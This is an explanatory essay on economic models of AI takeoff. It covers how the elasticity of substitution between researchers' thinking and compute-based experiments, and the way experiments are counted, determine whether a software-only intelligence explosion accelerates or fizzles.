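# How the Substitutability of Thinking and Experiments Shapes AI Takeoff Models

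## Research inputs, the elasticity of substitution and types of growth

AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, usually because they have taken over much of the work of improving AI. People who forecast its speed mostly borrow equations from growth economics, the study of why output per person rises over decades. In those equations, technical progress comes from research, which needs both thinking and experiments. AI could make thinking very cheap and plentiful within a few years, while doing much less to increase the supply of experiments. So a forecast depends heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

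### Thinking and experiments

Cognitive labor is the thinking that goes into research, whether humans or AI systems do it. In an AI laboratory, it includes inventing training methods, writing code and deciding which experiments are worth running, and the experimental input is research compute, the chip time those experiments use. The economist Karthik Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and that compute is useful only if researchers supply ideas worth testing.

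AI systems already supply part of the cognitive labor. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the company's compute allocation, so one laboratory now publishes some information about each input.

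A biology laboratory has the same structure, but its experiments are slower. Its cognitive labor goes into hypotheses, study designs and data analysis, and its experimental input consists of cell cultures, instruments, animals and patients in trials. Thinking a thousand times faster would not shorten an experiment that requires waiting for mice to age.

Thinking can replace some experiments, though. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that more labor can go into designing experiments carefully, choosing among them and trying ideas at small scale first. They also give the skeptics' reply that researchers must eventually test an idea in a compute-intensive run. Both points are surely true to some degree, so modelers want to measure how easily thinking can substitute for experiments.

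### From research effort to technology

Most takeoff models start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the existing level of technology. The usual version goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software, it might be the amount of useful work a given quantity of compute yields. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

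The exponent φ captures how existing technology affects the search for more of it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ·A^(φ−1)·R^λ. If φ is below one, the exponent on A is negative, so the same effort brings a smaller and smaller percentage gain as technology advances. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their literature review *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish two ways it can happen. If φ is between zero and one, old discoveries still help with new ones, but the help grows more slowly than the level of technology. If φ is below zero, the depletion of easy discoveries outweighs the help from old ones. They infer that φ has historically been below one, because the number of researchers has grown enormously while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. The most extensive study they cite, by Bloom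 and colleagues, estimates φ at −2.1.

The exponent λ describes how crowding among researchers working at the same time affects progress. Doubling research effort doubles progress when λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when λ = 0.5, because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

Returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), combine the two exponents. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Many papers write β for 1 − φ, so r becomes λ/β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports estimates of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, from Bloom and colleagues, and 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for the chess program Stockfish. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, in the later version by Trammell and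 Korinek (2023), gives a value near 5 for semiconductors, but that value holds only if chip research gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. Trammell and Korinek also warn that the data give a much better estimate of the ratio than of its parts, because low λ with φ near one can produce the same r as high λ with φ well below one.

The value r = 1 separates a process that slows down from one that speeds up, provided that AI systems do all the research, their effective number rises in step with A, and experiments never hold them back.

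The equation allows R to be a headcount of researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill object to this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Even a low λ would then not limit progress at a given moment, so an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. Including experiments in R is one way to fix the model, though it does not capture the waiting time.

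### How the two inputs combine

Let L be cognitive labor and K the experimental input. Modelers usually combine them with a CES function, a production formula in which the elasticity of substitution is the same at every mix of inputs:

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between zero and one, reflects how important experiments are at the starting point. The substitution parameter ρ controls how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 to ρ = 0.5.

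The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory wants the same research effort as before at the lowest cost. It will raise its compute per researcher by a factor of about 1.4 if σ = 0.5, and by a factor of four if σ = 2.

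Inputs with σ below one are complements, and inputs with σ above one are substitutes. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, illustrates the two with left and right shoes, and with butter and margarine. A second left shoe is worth almost nothing without its partner, whereas more margarine does nearly as well as more butter. (The everyday sense of "complement" is looser. At any finite σ, an extra experiment is worth more to a laboratory that has more thinkers.)

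At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^γ·L^(1−γ). Tadepalli uses a version with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kwa calculates that in this version, with compute constant, doubling the pace of research requires about 3.5 times as much labor. Each further doubling requires another factor of 3.5, and there is no limit to how far additional labor can raise the pace.

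Below σ = 1 they do run out. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero as L grows. In the limit the labor term disappears from the brackets, leaving (γ·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals

γ^(1/ρ)·K

This is the most research effort that unlimited cognitive labor can produce when the experimental input, K, is constant. The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the experiments doubles the ceiling. When ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit, so there is no ceiling.

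The table gives research effort for K = 1 and γ = 0.5, as a multiple of its value at L = 1.

| σ | ρ | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 17 | 42,000 | none |

With ten times the labor, the rows are still close together. With a million times the labor, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 7,000. This makes σ hard to infer from experience. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. If L merely doubles, the formula gives 1.38 times the effort at σ = 0.71 and 1.43 times at σ = 1.25, a gap too small to detect in any real measure of research. Economists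 can still estimate σ from prices and input ratios. But the million column also assumes that σ stays constant across an enormous change in the mix of inputs, and nobody has observed research under such conditions.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ as σ approaches one. By Forethought's figures, the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Between the last two values, σ rises only from 0.83 to 0.91, but the ceiling grows 32-fold.

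The weight γ gets less attention than it deserves. Forethought calls it less important for its purposes and sets it to 0.5. When L and K both start at one and the laboratory minimizes its costs, γ equals the experimental input's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about 0.67 of that spending at leading AI companies, while the Cobb-Douglas version above uses 0.45. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 7 with a weight of 0.67 and about 54 with a weight of 0.45, so two modelers who agree about σ could still disagree this much about the ceiling.

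Trammell and Korinek observe that a CES function requires some of both inputs only when ρ is zero or negative, so when σ is above one, research can proceed without experiments. With σ = 1.25 and γ = 0.5, a laboratory that ran no experiments would still produce research effort equal to L/32. At L = 1,000,000 that is about 31,000, or roughly three quarters of the 42,000 in the table. This may be a reasonable description of mathematics, but it is hard to believe of drug development, and for AI research it would mean finding better training methods without ever training anything.

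### Types of growth

How technology grows over time depends on both φ and how effort changes. If effort is constant and φ is below one, each doubling of technology takes longer than the one before, though technology still grows without limit. For example, if φ = 0, technology gains the same absolute amount every year, so when the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years.

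Steady exponential growth means that every doubling takes the same time. Constant effort produces it only if φ is exactly one. If φ is below one, steady growth requires rising effort. When R grows at a constant percentage rate, technology settles into growth at r times that rate. According to the standard explanation, rich countries kept adding researchers, which has kept their growth fairly steady even as ideas became harder to find.

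In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds. In one, which they call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but technology or output is still finite at every date. The later version of their paper gives the example of a robot population that doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on, soon becoming absurdly large but never infinite.

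A Type II explosion is a singularity, a model path on which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek illustrate it with φ = 2 and constant effort, so the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. If the first doubling takes one period, the growth rate has then doubled, so the second doubling takes half a period and the third a quarter. The doubling times add up to two periods, at which point technology becomes infinite. As Trammell and Korinek note, no physical process can do this, and none can grow exponentially forever either. They treat such paths as descriptions of how growth might look for a while, until land, energy or something else that used to be plentiful becomes scarce.

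A ceiling on research effort limits the speed of progress but not the level of technology. Suppose σ is below one, K is constant and cognitive labor grows without limit. Growth accelerates while effort climbs toward γ^(1/ρ)·K. Effort is then nearly constant, and if φ is below one, growth slows again. With φ = 0, λ = 1 and the ceiling of 5.7 from the table's first row, a laboratory that used to add one unit of technology a year eventually adds 5.7 units a year and continues at that rate.

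Forethought treats the ceiling as a maximum speed, so a ceiling of 32 means software progress can be at most 32 times as fast as today's. This assumes λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the same ceiling on effort would allow progress only 5.7 times as fast at a given level of technology. The ceiling is also fixed only while research compute, K, is fixed. If a laboratory's K grows by a constant percentage every year, the ceiling rises at the same rate, and steady exponential progress is possible again even with σ well below one.

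## Why a software-only intelligence explosion depends on whether the elasticity exceeds one

A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with hardware fixed. Modelers hold hardware fixed because they are studying a process too fast for new chips to contribute much. This assumption matters because fixed research compute caps research effort whenever σ is below one. Whitfill and Wu modeled how this cap affects the feedback loop between AI systems and AI research, and in their model the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below one.

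### How better software becomes more cognitive labor

Whitfill and Wu suppose that someone builds an AI system able to do everything a human AI researcher does. Each copy needs c units of effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by the quality of the software, A. If a laboratory has K_inf of inference compute (the chips that run finished models), its cognitive labor is

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers. As A rises, H becomes negligible and L grows in proportion to A. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the research workforce, although the laboratory has hired nobody and bought no chips.

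The number of researchers grows, but the new ones are no smarter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labor explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Whitfill and Wu also hold the experimental input, K, constant, so in their basic model better software does not reduce the resources an experiment needs.

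### The three conditions

With the CES function as research effort, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·[γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(λ/ρ)

Since L is proportional to A, the right side eventually behaves like A raised to some power p, and the growth rate of A behaves like A^(p−1). If p is below one, the growth rate falls as software improves. If p is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and A becomes infinite in finite time. So we only need to find p in each case.

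When σ is above one, the labor term grows without limit and dominates the compute term. Research effort becomes proportional to L, and therefore to A, so p = φ + λ. When σ is exactly one, effort is K^γ·L^(1−γ), so A enters with the smaller exponent 1 − γ and p = φ + (1 − γ)λ. When σ is below one, the labor term shrinks toward zero and effort approaches its ceiling, which removes the feedback through labor and leaves p = φ.

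| σ | Condition for an explosion | The same condition in terms of r, if φ is below one |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | impossible |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible because a constant staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. Each discovery would have to make the next percentage gain easier to achieve, and the historical evidence is against this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below one, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find no self-sustaining acceleration without some further feedback loop. They describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, even though leading laboratories have doubled or tripled their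 staff every year. If φ were above one, progress should have sped up even without the extra people.

When σ is above 1, the condition for a software-only intelligence explosion is the familiar r > 1. Epoch AI used this condition when estimating the returns to software research, because its model counted cognitive labor as the only input. Epoch warned that this assumption would overstate the case for a singularity if experiments also matter. Anyone who compares an estimate of r with 1 in effect makes the same assumption.

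At σ = 1, the threshold for r is higher and depends on γ. If compute has a weight of 0.45, r must exceed 1.8, and if the weight is 0.67, r must exceed 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of r. The central values are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.26 in two studies of computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, and one other study gives only a range of 1 to 4. Most of these values exceed the threshold for σ above one. At σ = 1, only the language-model value exceeds the threshold with the lower compute weight, and no central value does with the higher weight.

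People who agree on the elasticity σ can still disagree about whether a software-only explosion would happen. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill take σ = 1 and a compute weight of about two thirds, and find that effective returns fall roughly threefold, to below one. But Forethought also considered σ = 1 and judged the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion.

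### Why a smooth parameter produces a sharp flip

Whether σ is 0.99 or 1.01 makes little difference to whether progress is accelerating at a particular moment, even though the two values lead to opposite long-run outcomes.

Suppose A rises by one percent. Ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of A by 1 − φ percent. Cognitive labor also rises by one percent, and that raises research effort by s percent, where

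s = (1 − γ)·L^ρ / [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]

Call s the share of cognitive labor in research effort. The additional effort raises the growth rate by λ·s percent. Progress therefore accelerates when λ·s exceeds 1 − φ, which is the same as

s > 1/r

Cognitive labor must account for more than a third of research effort if r = 3, and more than five sixths if r = 1.2.

As labor grows, s approaches zero if σ is below one, stays at 1 − γ if σ equals one, and approaches one if σ is above one. This limit jumps at σ = 1, but at any given amount of labor, s changes smoothly with σ. For example, if labor has grown a thousandfold and γ = 0.5, s is 0.48 at ρ = −0.01 and 0.52 at ρ = 0.01, a difference too small to notice.

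Cunningham and colleagues generalize the test by multiplying the return to research by two elasticities: how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself when the product exceeds one. This version allows better algorithms to produce smarter researchers as well as more of them. If a one percent improvement in software raised effective cognitive labor by two percent, the required share would fall to half of 1/r. But when σ is below one, the share s goes to zero, so it eventually falls below even this lower threshold, or any other.

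They also show that a laboratory could measure s. If the laboratory minimizes its costs, an input's share in research effort equals its share of research spending. The laboratory could therefore track the share it spends on cognitive labor, human and artificial, as AI labor gets cheaper. A falling share would suggest that thinking and experiments are complements. Outsiders cannot do this yet. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. They do cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is weak evidence that the two are substitutes, because the share presumably started very low and could have risen simply because the models had become good enough to use.

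Using the data available in September, they estimated that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 percent, but thought the staff survey behind that figure was very likely too optimistic. They also thought the gain had been rising.

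### A worked example

The numbers below are original calculations from the equations above, not published results. If γ = 0.5 and K and L are scaled so that both start at one, the test s > 1/r simplifies to L^ρ > 1/(r − 1). With r = 3, this becomes L^ρ > 0.5.

At ρ = −0.4, acceleration ends once cognitive labor has grown 5.7-fold. It ends after 32-fold growth at ρ = −0.2 and after 1,024-fold growth at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = 0 it never ends, since s stays at one half and the threshold is one third. (The same three numbers appeared earlier as ceilings on research effort. They coincide only because r = 3 and γ = 0.5, and they measure different things.)

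The table shows the growth rate of software, A, along each path as a multiple of the initial growth rate, after software and cognitive labor have both grown by the factor at the top of the column. The values are for λ = 1 and φ = 2/3.

| σ | ρ | Acceleration ends after | Growth rate at 10-fold | at 1,000-fold | at 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7-fold growth | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
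| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold growth | 1.29 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024-fold growth | 1.37 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | never | 1.47 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.11 | 0.1 | never | 1.57 | 5.7 | 92 |

Suppose that software efficiency initially triples every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use. The first tenfold improvement then takes about 21 months at σ = 0.91, and the time at σ = 1.11 differs by less than a month. At σ = 0.71 it takes 23 months. A laboratory could go through nearly two years of this process without any good way to tell which row it was in. Ord points out more generally that returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode.

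The paths separate later. A millionfold improvement takes 8.6 years at σ = 0.91 and 3.7 years at σ = 1.11. When each path reaches that level, growth at σ = 0.91 has almost fallen back to its starting rate, while growth at σ = 1.11 is 92 times its starting rate and still rising.

Forethought made a similar comparison and judged that values of ρ in its preferred range, −0.2 to 0, give significantly different results only after cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. In the thousandfold column, software is already improving three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, where the acceleration ended long before.

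A lower r can matter more than whether σ exceeds 1. With r = 1.2, close to several of the published estimates, s must exceed 0.83 for progress to accelerate. At σ = 1, s stays at 0.5, so progress slows from the start. At σ = 1.25, s also begins at 0.5 and reaches 0.83 only after cognitive labor has grown about 3,000-fold. Until then growth slows, to about 30 percent of its starting rate when λ = 1, and it returns to the starting rate only after software has improved more than 600-million-fold. This path meets Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, but in practice it is a slowdown.

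Tadepalli uses "software intelligence explosion" only for acceleration that persists in the limit, which excludes every path with σ below one if φ is also below one. But with σ just below one, at ρ = −0.01 and r = 3, acceleration would continue until cognitive labor had grown by a factor of about 10^30. Physical limits would surely stop it first. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and say that even a local one would be notable.

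The example also assumes that AI labor initially equals the human labor it replaces. A laboratory with a large stock of inference chips might instead start with AI labor equal to a hundred times its old workforce. At ρ = −0.4, research effort would then jump to 3.9 times its old level, but progress would slow from then on, because acceleration ends once labor has grown 5.7-fold. So a low σ allows a large, sudden increase in the pace of research and rules out only an increase that keeps reinforcing itself.

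### Epoch's order-of-magnitude claim

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes them complements. It argues that if AI research were similar, any software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

Epoch does not show the calculation. Forethought was unsure where the figure came from and tried to reconstruct it from the ceiling on research effort, which is about 6 at ρ = −0.4. But that ceiling limits how fast software can improve, while Epoch's claim is about how much it improves before the process runs down, which the share test gives directly.

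An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43. With γ = 0.5 and r = 3, acceleration ends when software efficiency has improved fivefold. It ends before a tenfold improvement for any r below about 3.7, which covers every central estimate in Tadepalli's list. At r = 4, acceleration would last until a 13-fold improvement. The end point also depends on the weight on compute. With r = 3, a weight of 0.45 moves it to an eightfold improvement, and with a weight of 0.67 acceleration never begins.

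The arithmetic supports Epoch if "fizzle" means that acceleration ends, but progress can remain rapid after that. With σ = 0.7, r = 3 and λ = 1, the growth rate peaks at only 14 percent above its starting value, but it stays above that value until software has improved 29-fold, which takes a little under three years if efficiency initially triples every year. Software then keeps improving, but at a declining percentage rate.

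The weak point in Epoch's argument is the value of σ. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research and could not rule out a value of one or more. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fall on opposite sides of one. Within Forethought's preferred range for ρ, acceleration at r = 3 could end after a 32-fold improvement or continue indefinitely, so a modest revision of σ would be enough to overturn Epoch's conclusion.

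### The time around the feedback loop

When σ is one or more and r is high enough, A becomes infinite at a definite date. In the example with σ = 1.11, software improves a millionfold in 3.7 years and then without limit in about one more week. AI systems would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement within that week.

Ord argues that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous. In a differential equation, each tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but a laboratory has to design, train and test an improved system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and A grows without bound over successive cycles.

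For example, if the first loop takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many loops fit into one year, and adding the same amount to A in every loop is enough for a singularity. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and no finite gain per loop is large enough to produce a singularity. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies A by 2^A each time, which still leaves A finite at every date.

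A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity at any value of σ, and Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. Rewriting the scaffolding software around a model may take seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to stop producing gains if the model stays the same.

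If experiments have a minimum duration, A can't become infinite in finite time, but the equations for σ above one still imply extremely fast growth. Suppose every loop takes one month, with r = 3 and λ = 1 as before. Each loop eventually raises A to the power 5/3, apart from a constant factor, so the number of digits in A grows by about two thirds every month. In Trammell and Korinek's terms, this is a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but the level is always finite. With σ and φ both below one, growth is eventually slower than exponential whether or not the loop has a minimum length, so the dividing line stays at σ = 1.

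But a minimum duration also makes it harder to believe that σ stays above one for long. On the path just described, software would soon improve more than a millionfold between one round of experiments and the next. Researchers would have to work out all those gains from a single month's results.

Ord finds it plausible that each loop would instead improve software by a roughly constant percentage. Progress would accelerate as long as AI kept shortening the loop, then continue exponentially at a faster, steady rate once the loop could get no shorter. If each loop improved software by 10 percent, for instance, cutting it from six months to a minimum of one would raise annual growth from 21 percent to 214 percent. Calendar time is then another input to research that neither more thinkers nor more chips can replace. In drug development, where a single trial can last years, this limit would apply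 much sooner than in software.

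## How the definition of an experiment changes the estimate and the outcome

The previous section held research compute fixed and treated it as a fixed supply of experiments. But if a laboratory's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train the same model on half as many chips, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the chips it already has. Whether this gives researchers more experiments depends on what they need to test. Modelers who disagree about that can reach opposite forecasts even when they agree on σ, and they can also get opposite estimates of σ from the same data.

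### Three ways to count experiments

Raw research compute is the number of operations that the research chips perform. It is the K in the equations so far, and better software does not change it.

A fixed-capability count is the number of models of a given quality that a laboratory could train. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this count, chips that could run one GPT-2-level experiment in 2019 could run 700 in 2026.

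A near-frontier count includes only experiments close in size to the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu write it as

E = x·K_res/K_tra

where K_res is research compute and K_tra is the compute that goes into training the laboratory's models. The factor x, which is at least one, allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. A laboratory that increases both its research compute and its largest training run tenfold has ten times the raw compute but no more near-frontier experiments.

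### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Suppose that fixed-capability experiments are the right input. With hardware fixed, their number is proportional to A·K, while the number of AI researchers is A·K_inf/c, as before. Leaving out the few human researchers, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(A·K, A·K_inf/c)^λ

where F is the CES function. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so A can move outside the brackets:

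dA/dt = θ·F(K, K_inf/c)^λ·A^(φ+λ)

Every factor before the last is now constant, so software growth is explosive if φ + λ exceeds one, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity still affects the constant, and therefore the speed of growth, but the ratio of thinkers to experiments stays fixed, so neither can become scarce relative to the other. Forethought makes the same point in words, arguing that the compute objection assumed a fixed supply of experiments when that supply would grow.

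A weaker assumption is that experiments gain only as A^e, with e between zero and one. When σ is below one, the slower-growing input limits research effort, so effort eventually grows as A^e and the condition becomes

φ + eλ > 1

If φ is below one, this condition is equivalent to r > 1/e. Raw compute corresponds to e = 0, which gives the earlier condition φ > 1, and fixed-capability experiments correspond to e = 1. At σ = 1, the condition is r > 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)), and above σ = 1 it is still r > 1.

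With e = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2, and none of the central estimates Tadepalli collects is that high. The highest, 1.89 for language models, would require e above 0.53, and an r of 1.2 would require e above 0.83.

The table extends the worked example from the previous section (r = 3, λ = 1, γ = 0.5) and is likewise an original calculation. It gives the growth rate of software after a millionfold improvement, as a multiple of the initial rate.

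| e | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 92 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 568 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0.71, the process has nearly stalled if e = 0, but runs 49 times as fast as at the start if e = 0.5. Raising σ to 1 while keeping e at 0 makes it run only 10 times as fast. So a modeler who puts a lot of effort into σ but assumes e = 0 without comment may have fixed the more important parameter without realizing it.

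It is hard to know what e should be because most experiments train models, whereas AI researchers think through inference. An efficiency gain in inference need not carry over to training. For example, multi-query attention reduces memory traffic while a model generates text, but Epoch AI puts its benefit for training at 1x, meaning no gain. A series of such changes would multiply the number of AI researchers without increasing the number of experiments.

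However, some research compute already goes to inference. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's research and development includes synthetic data generation, in which models write training material for other models. If more research takes this form, the two efficiencies should move closer together.

One can also give each kind of efficiency its own idea production function. If the inputs are complements and φ is below one for both kinds, an explosion requires φ + λ above one for both, because the kind that improves more slowly holds back the other. This requirement may be less demanding than it sounds, because a laboratory could assign more of its researchers to whichever kind was lagging.

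The pessimistic result returns when experiments are defined as near-frontier runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic advances improve research runs and the largest training run by the same proportion, so the advances cancel out of E = K_res/K_tra. If hardware is fixed, E is constant, and an explosion again requires φ > 1 when σ < 1.

There are two ways around this. AI researchers might become better than people at extrapolating from small runs, so that x rises with A. If x grows as A^e, the condition is again φ + eλ > 1. Or the laboratory could keep its largest model at the same capability and use each software gain to train it with less compute. K_tra would fall, and the number of near-frontier experiments would rise in proportion to A. The laboratory would then have a rapidly growing population of AI researchers of constant ability, which it could later use to develop a smarter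 model. It is unclear how long researchers could keep learning useful things while the frontier stayed fixed.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for both raw compute and near-frontier experiments, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The unit of observation is one laboratory in one year, and there are 27 of them. (The years the paper lists for each laboratory add up to only 25.)

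The method assumes that each laboratory minimizes its costs, in which case its purchases satisfy

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

where H is headcount, w the wage and p the price of compute. So σ is the slope in a regression of the compute-to-labor ratio on relative prices. Each laboratory has its own constant, which means that the slope comes from changes within laboratories over time. For near-frontier experiments, the price of one experiment is proportional to p·K_tra, and the equation gains a term:

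ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln K_tra

Whitfill and Wu assembled their data from incomplete sources. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. For training compute, they added up the figures for each laboratory's models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and reused the previous year's total when a laboratory had no major release. They estimated research compute as a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

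Their best wage data are DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, when it still filed as a nonprofit. They filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news stories, assuming that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. The price of compute is the rental rate per operation for the chips each laboratory was probably using, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork.

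The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
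| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The near-frontier estimate of the elasticity is negative, which the model doesn't allow, so Whitfill and Wu read it as zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinkers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Raw compute and labor, by contrast, look like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the underlying data, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, both estimates are more than two standard errors from one, with the near-frontier estimate below it and the raw-compute estimate above it.

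### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion than the relative price fell. That is consistent with compute and labor being substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories kept buying them, which we would expect if these experiments and labor were complements.

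The estimated elasticity depends directly on how experiments are counted. Suppose that in a hypothetical lab, every year the wage doubles relative to the price of compute, headcount doubles, software efficiency doubles, and research and training compute both grow eightfold. The elasticity is then the logarithm of the factor by which experiments per employee change, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the wage changes relative to the price of an experiment.

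| Experimental input | Experiments per employee | Wage relative to price of an experiment | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | × 4 | × 2 | 2 |
| Fixed-capability experiments | × 8 | × 4 | 1.5 |
| Near-frontier experiments | × 1/2 | × 1/4 | 0.5 |

The reversal in the last row does not depend on the particular numbers. Switching from raw compute to near-frontier experiments divides both growth factors by the growth of training runs. As long as training runs grow faster than the wage rises relative to the price of compute, steady trends that put σ above one for raw compute put it below one for near-frontier experiments. Another ten years of similar trends would therefore not resolve the disagreement. Resolving it would require knowing which kind of experiment researchers use.

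The trends explain why the near-frontier estimate is below one but not why it is zero, which is mostly due to the imputed research compute. K_res is always a third of K_tra, so the left side of the regression is training compute per employee, apart from a constant. Training compute also appears on the right, which leaves only headcount to explain. The coefficient that Whitfill and Wu interpret as σ is therefore minus the response of headcount to relative wages at a given level of training compute. A value of −0.10 means that a one percent higher relative wage went with about 0.1 percent more staff. This is weak evidence that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

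Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on relative prices, but it changes a great deal. In principle, this is evidence against raw compute. However, the research figures are built from the training figures, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the regression. That error alone could shift the coefficient even if raw compute were the right input.

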